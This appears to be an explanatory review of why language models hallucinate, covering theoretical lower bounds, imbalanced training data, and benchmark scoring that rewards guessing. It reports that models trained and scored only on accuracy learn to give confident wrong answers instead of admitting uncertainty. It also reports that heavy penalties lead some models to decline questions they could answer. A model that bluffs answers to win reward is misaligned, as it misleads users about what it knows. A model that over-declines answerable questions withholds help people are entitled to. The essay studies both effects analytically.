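| Mistral-7B | 36.6% | 59.4% | 49.8% | 70.5% |
| GPT-J-6B | 24.0% | 45.9% | 28.8% | 76.0% |
| Phi-2 (2.8 billion weights) | 23.1% | 50.1% | 32.6% | 67.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 16.5% | 26.3% | 30.4% | 60.0% |

The rate rose with the imbalance in every model. All the training examples were consistent with one another, so errors in the data can't be the cause.

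Zhang and colleagues also conclude that larger models hallucinate more, but the evidence for this is weaker. The table compares models from different families, which differ in much more than size. Within the Pythia family, the average hallucination rate on random sequences of tokens rose only from 77.3% with 160 million weights to 82.1% with 2.8 billion. At an imbalance of 100 to 1, the largest Pythia model did slightly better than the smallest. Wong found the opposite trend in toy models, where smaller models produced more artifacts, although Wong counted confident answers to beginnings the models had never seen.

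The link to generalisation depends on how Zhang and colleagues measured it, which was by checking how far different training examples push the model's weights in the same direction. Strong agreement suggests that the model is learning something the examples share, which usually helps it with new cases. This measure rose together with hallucination, and both rose when the researchers increased weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small and tends to improve generalisation.

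However, the measure does not test models on new questions. Most examples in these training sets share the common answer, which is wrong for the rare condition, so a model that learns this pattern more strongly is likely to make the error more often. The experiments therefore support the narrower claim that relying on a dominant pattern reduces accuracy on the exceptions. The models also seem to have kept some information about the exceptions, because a method that needs no further training reduced hallucinations by 11.2% to 39.4%. It does this by counteracting the influence of the dominant condition as the model chooses each token.

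### Facts that appear only once

Training a model on true statements can lead it to make false ones, as the example of birthdays shows. Suppose a model learns from 1,000 true statements of birthdays, 200 of which are about people the text mentions only once. We can estimate how often the next statement from the same source would be about someone new by removing one of the 1,000 at random. The other 999 leave that person out only if the removed statement was one of the 200, which happens 20% of the time. So about 20% of further statements would be about new people.

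Pretraining pushes a model to produce each kind of statement about as often as it appears in the training data. The model should therefore state a new person's birthday about 20% of the time. It can only guess these dates, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for each person, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a theorem of this kind. With a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets of *n* documents,

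hallucination rate ≥ *m* − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

where *m* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*. The theorem assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods and that each document states at most one fact. The facts must be arbitrary, meaning that no rule connects them, and no unseen fact may be far more probable than the rest. The model also writes freely, without a prompt.

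With one true birthday for every 364 false ones, the third term is 300/364, or 82%, which more than cancels the 20%, so the theorem guarantees nothing about birthdays. The theorem is useful for facts with a vast number of plausible false versions, such as who ate what for lunch, where and why.

A later theorem closes this gap. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues allow for prompts and for answers such as "I don't know", and their bound for arbitrary facts is

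error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − miscalibration

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share of them that answer a question found nowhere else in the data, and *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, *E* is 364. With a share of 20% and 100 million examples, a perfectly calibrated model would give false answers at least 18% of the time (20% − 0.5% − 1.5%). With one million examples, this lower bound drops to about 8%. Some calibrated model provably has an error rate barely above *s*, so the bound can't be much higher than *s*.

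Neither theorem gives a reason to expect errors on facts that appear often, such as the capitals of countries, and Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong. They also thought models need not invent references, because most publications appear in many places, including authors' web pages, indexes and other papers' reference lists. Early models invented many references anyway, and Kalai and Vempala suggested limited capacity as a possible cause. This fits Queen and Zou's later finding that recent models rarely invent references.

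### Writing is harder than judging

Rare facts are only one source of error. Kalai and colleagues proved a more general result in 2025 by turning a language model into a judge of whether a statement is valid. Let |E| be the number of possible false statements and |V| the number of valid ones. The judge calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The test mixes equal shares of valid statements from the training source and false ones picked at random. Then

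error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. If the judge is wrong 15% of the time and the last two terms are small, the model will make false statements at least about 30% of the time when it writes.

The judge can go wrong in two ways, and each implies errors in writing. If it accepts a false statement, the model writes that statement with probability above 1/|E|. In the test, that mistake adds only half of 1/|E| to the judge's error rate, because false statements make up half of the mix. The factor of 2 comes from this difference.

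If the judge rejects a valid statement, the argument depends on calibration. A calibrated model gives the statements below the threshold about as much total probability as they have in real text. The valid ones can account for only a little of that total, because each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to false statements.

The theorem applies whatever the cause of misjudgement, so it also covers models that are badly suited to a task. An old type of model predicted each word from only the two words before it. For both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", its input is just "out of". It therefore can't distinguish when "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, and will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

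Letter counting is a modern example. DeepSeek-V3 receives "DEEPSEEK" as a few tokens, not as letters, and miscounted the Ds. DeepSeek-R1 wrote out the letters one by one in its chain of thought and reached the right answer, 1.

Calibration has an unusual meaning in these theorems, where it compares how often a model produces statements with how often they occur in real text. Pretraining tends to make the calibration error δ small, because if scaling some of the probabilities up or down improved the model's predictions, training would already have scaled them. If later training teaches the model to write "I don't know" where real text would give a date, the model becomes less calibrated in this sense, even though its stated confidence may match its accuracy perfectly. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that doesn't hallucinate to be poorly calibrated.

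### Avoiding errors or covering everything

A different theorem, from *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024), concerns how much of the truth a model can express. The paper defines a "language" as an infinite set of valid strings. The model sees random examples from one language, knows only that the language belongs to a certain collection of languages, and has to produce new valid strings. It is consistent if, with enough examples, it produces no invalid strings. It has breadth if it can eventually produce every valid string that it hasn't seen.

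Suppose the strings are the positive whole numbers, and either all of them are valid or all but one are. After any number of examples, some numbers will still be missing. The smallest missing number might be invalid, or it might not have come up yet.

A cautious model can always become consistent. After *n* examples, it offers only numbers above *n*, so it eventually passes the forbidden number, if there is one. But it then leaves out valid numbers. To have breadth as well, it would have to work out which number, if any, is forbidden. No finite list of valid numbers is enough for this, because any number missing from the list might be the forbidden one. A single negative example, such as "17 is invalid", would identify the forbidden number.

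Kalavasis and colleagues proved that this conflict arises for most collections of languages and for a large class of models, including those that predict the next token. Earlier work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that consistency alone is possible for every collection whose languages can be listed one by one. A model can achieve both consistency and breadth for all those collections if it also sees invalid strings labelled as invalid. Post-training can supply such examples, for instance when people mark answers as wrong.

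Under this theorem's strict standard, a model fails if it gives any invalid string a probability above zero, so the theorem doesn't show how often a real model would produce a falsehood. A useful assistant also doesn't need to be able to produce every true sentence (full breadth).

### Why guessing pays

These theorems concern what a model learns from examples of text. Developers then train models further, partly to reduce false statements, so something else must explain why models still make them. Kalai and colleagues blame the way benchmarks score answers.

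When a benchmark counts only right answers, guessing never lowers the score. If a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, a wrong answer must lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points for abstaining to be the better choice whenever confidence is below a threshold *t*. The table applies this penalty to an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score if the model answers | Better choice |
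|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint.)

Few influential benchmarks have such penalties. Kalai and colleagues examined ten, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies to real users' requests on a 10-point scale. Under its instructions, an abstention could score 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

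They then tested whether scoring could discourage a method that reduces errors. The model answers a question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The table shows the results per 100 SimpleQA questions. The wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
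| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

A developer would reject the check for all four models if they looked only at accuracy, but would adopt it for all of them if they also applied a one-point penalty for errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when wrong answers aren't penalised and hold back when they are. For prompts with a rule that only right answers counted, the researchers replaced the agreement check with an instruction to pick the better of the two answers. Accuracy then rose by one or two points instead of falling.

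An open rubric also changed the comparison between two smaller models. Without one, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and declined 63.2% of the questions, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and declined 2.6%. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini had looked less knowledgeable only because it declined so often.

Stating the penalty did not make the models decline often enough. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but without the agreement check, all four larger models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had declined every question. Ordinary users also rarely state a penalty, so a model has to estimate how serious a mistake would be. The experiment shows which choice each scoring rule favours, but it does not show whether developers would train their models differently if leaderboards changed.

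### Improving on both counts

None of the lower bounds makes hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". If the database is right, the system never states a falsehood. The bound does not rule this out because the system is not calibrated to ordinary text. This example shows that a language model need not hallucinate, but the system hardly generalises, so it does not refute the claim that avoiding hallucination involves a trade-off.

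How much is lost by avoiding false statements depends on the model's knowledge. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, and their confidence matches their accuracy exactly. The older model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence, 30 with 60% and 20 with 10%. The newer model gives 70 answers with 90% confidence, 20 with 60% and 10 with 10%.

| Answers only when | Older model: right | Older model: wrong | Newer model: right | Newer model: wrong |
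|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 65 | 35 | 76 | 24 |
| More than 50% sure | 63 | 17 | 75 | 15 |
| More than 75% sure | 45 | 5 | 63 | 7 |

Each model faces a trade-off, because a stricter threshold removes right answers along with wrong ones. Despite this trade-off, a newer model can improve on both counts. At a threshold of 50%, the newer model gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the older model.

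Real models have made this kind of progress, as the rise in AA-Omniscience scores since 2025 shows. The errors that have faded also fit the theory fairly well. Queen and Zou classify invented references and failures at counting letters and at arithmetic in unusual number bases as expired. Letter counts and sums follow rules, and most references appear repeatedly in the training text. Hallucinations about niche subjects, where facts are more likely to appear only once, have weakened but not expired.

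A real model also has to estimate how likely each of its answers is to be right. If its estimates don't distinguish an answer with a 90% chance of being right from one with a 10% chance, a stricter confidence threshold removes right and wrong answers in the same proportion, so avoiding a few false answers means losing many useful ones. Better estimates would reduce this loss even if the model learned no new facts.

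### Did larger models become less reliable?

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence that models became more capable and less reliable at the same time. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, they compared 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models released between 2020 and 2023. Some were only pretrained, and others were also trained to follow instructions or avoid harmful replies. The tasks were addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and rearranging information such as a timetable. Each task came in 15 natural wordings.

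The researchers sorted replies into right, wrong and avoidant. Larger models with further training gave more right answers, and their results varied less with the wording of the prompt. But they also avoided far fewer questions, and often gave plausible wrong answers where earlier models had not answered. People frequently missed errors when they checked answers to difficult questions.

The models also failed on some easy questions while solving hard ones. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and no LLaMA model answered 60% of the easiest questions correctly. This uneven performance makes errors hard to predict. Someone who has seen a model add two 50-digit numbers is unlikely to check its answer to 3913 + 92.

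The "avoidant" category, however, includes text that fails to answer the question as well as refusals and admissions of ignorance. A raw pretrained model often continues a prompt with something irrelevant, which is harmless but not cautious. Avoidance may therefore have fallen partly because the models learned to reply to questions. The increase in wrong answers still matters, because a plausible wrong answer is harder for a user to notice than an irrelevant reply.

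The pattern does not hold for all later models. GPT-5-mini declines far more questions than the earlier o4-mini, and Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the strongest models of late 2026, has one of the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience. Both results concern short factual questions, where abstaining is simple. They don't show whether errors have become easier to predict from a question's difficulty. The advice some models gave to walk to a car wash suggests that capable models still get some easy questions wrong.

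### What this means for examples and written steps

A model given a few-shot prompt has to generalise from very little. Suppose the only demonstration is 2 → 4. Doubling, squaring and adding two all fit, and for an input of 5 they give 10, 25 and 7. A model that answers 10 has guessed the rule, and it is wrong if the user meant squaring. A second demonstration, 3 → 9, would rule out doubling and adding two.

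Most prompts contain only positive examples like these. The result on negative examples by Kalavasis and colleagues suggests that including a wrong answer marked as wrong might help, especially to show where a rule stops applying. But their theorem is about training on ever more examples from infinite languages, so it is only a hypothesis that it applies to a prompt with eight demonstrations.

Demonstrations can't supply a birthday that is missing from the weights unless they contain it. But "I don't know" is a valid reply in the theorem for arbitrary facts, so demonstrations that make this reply more likely can reduce errors without adding knowledge.

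Chain of thought helps with errors caused by a poorly suited model, such as miscounted letters, but it can't supply an arbitrary fact the model hasn't learned. At best, the steps lead the model to detect that it lacks the fact.

Training may discourage a model from admitting that it doesn't know an answer. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers has the same flaw as an accuracy benchmark, because abstaining scores no better than answering wrongly. Penalising wrong answers would change this incentive, but if the penalty is too high, the model will decline questions it could have answered. Something similar may have happened when an attempt to stop Qwen2.5-7B from inventing tools also lowered its score on real tool tasks.

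The theory explains some of the errors that come with these methods better than others:

| Error | Does the theory explain it? |
|---|---|
| Inventing an obscure person's birthday | Yes. No pattern in the training text gives the date. |
| Miscounting letters | Yes, as a poorly suited model. Written steps can correct it. |
| Following a common association and ignoring a rare condition | Partly. The experiments on imbalanced data show it, but the lower bounds don't predict which associations will win. |
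| Repeating a popular misconception | No. The theorems assume training text without errors. |
| Contradicting a document in the prompt | No. The model could check its answer against the document. |
| Carrying a wrong step forward | No. The bounds count false statements but don't describe how one leads to another. |
| Leaving a cue out of the stated reasoning | No. The final answer may even be true. |
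| Changing the answer when the demonstrations change order | No. The information is the same in every order. |

Order effects show the limits of the theory most clearly. The lower bounds apply to a model's average error over many prompts, so they allow accuracy to vary widely between orders of the same demonstrations. They also allow a model to give the same answer in every order, so developers could remove this kind of error without making the model worse at generalising.
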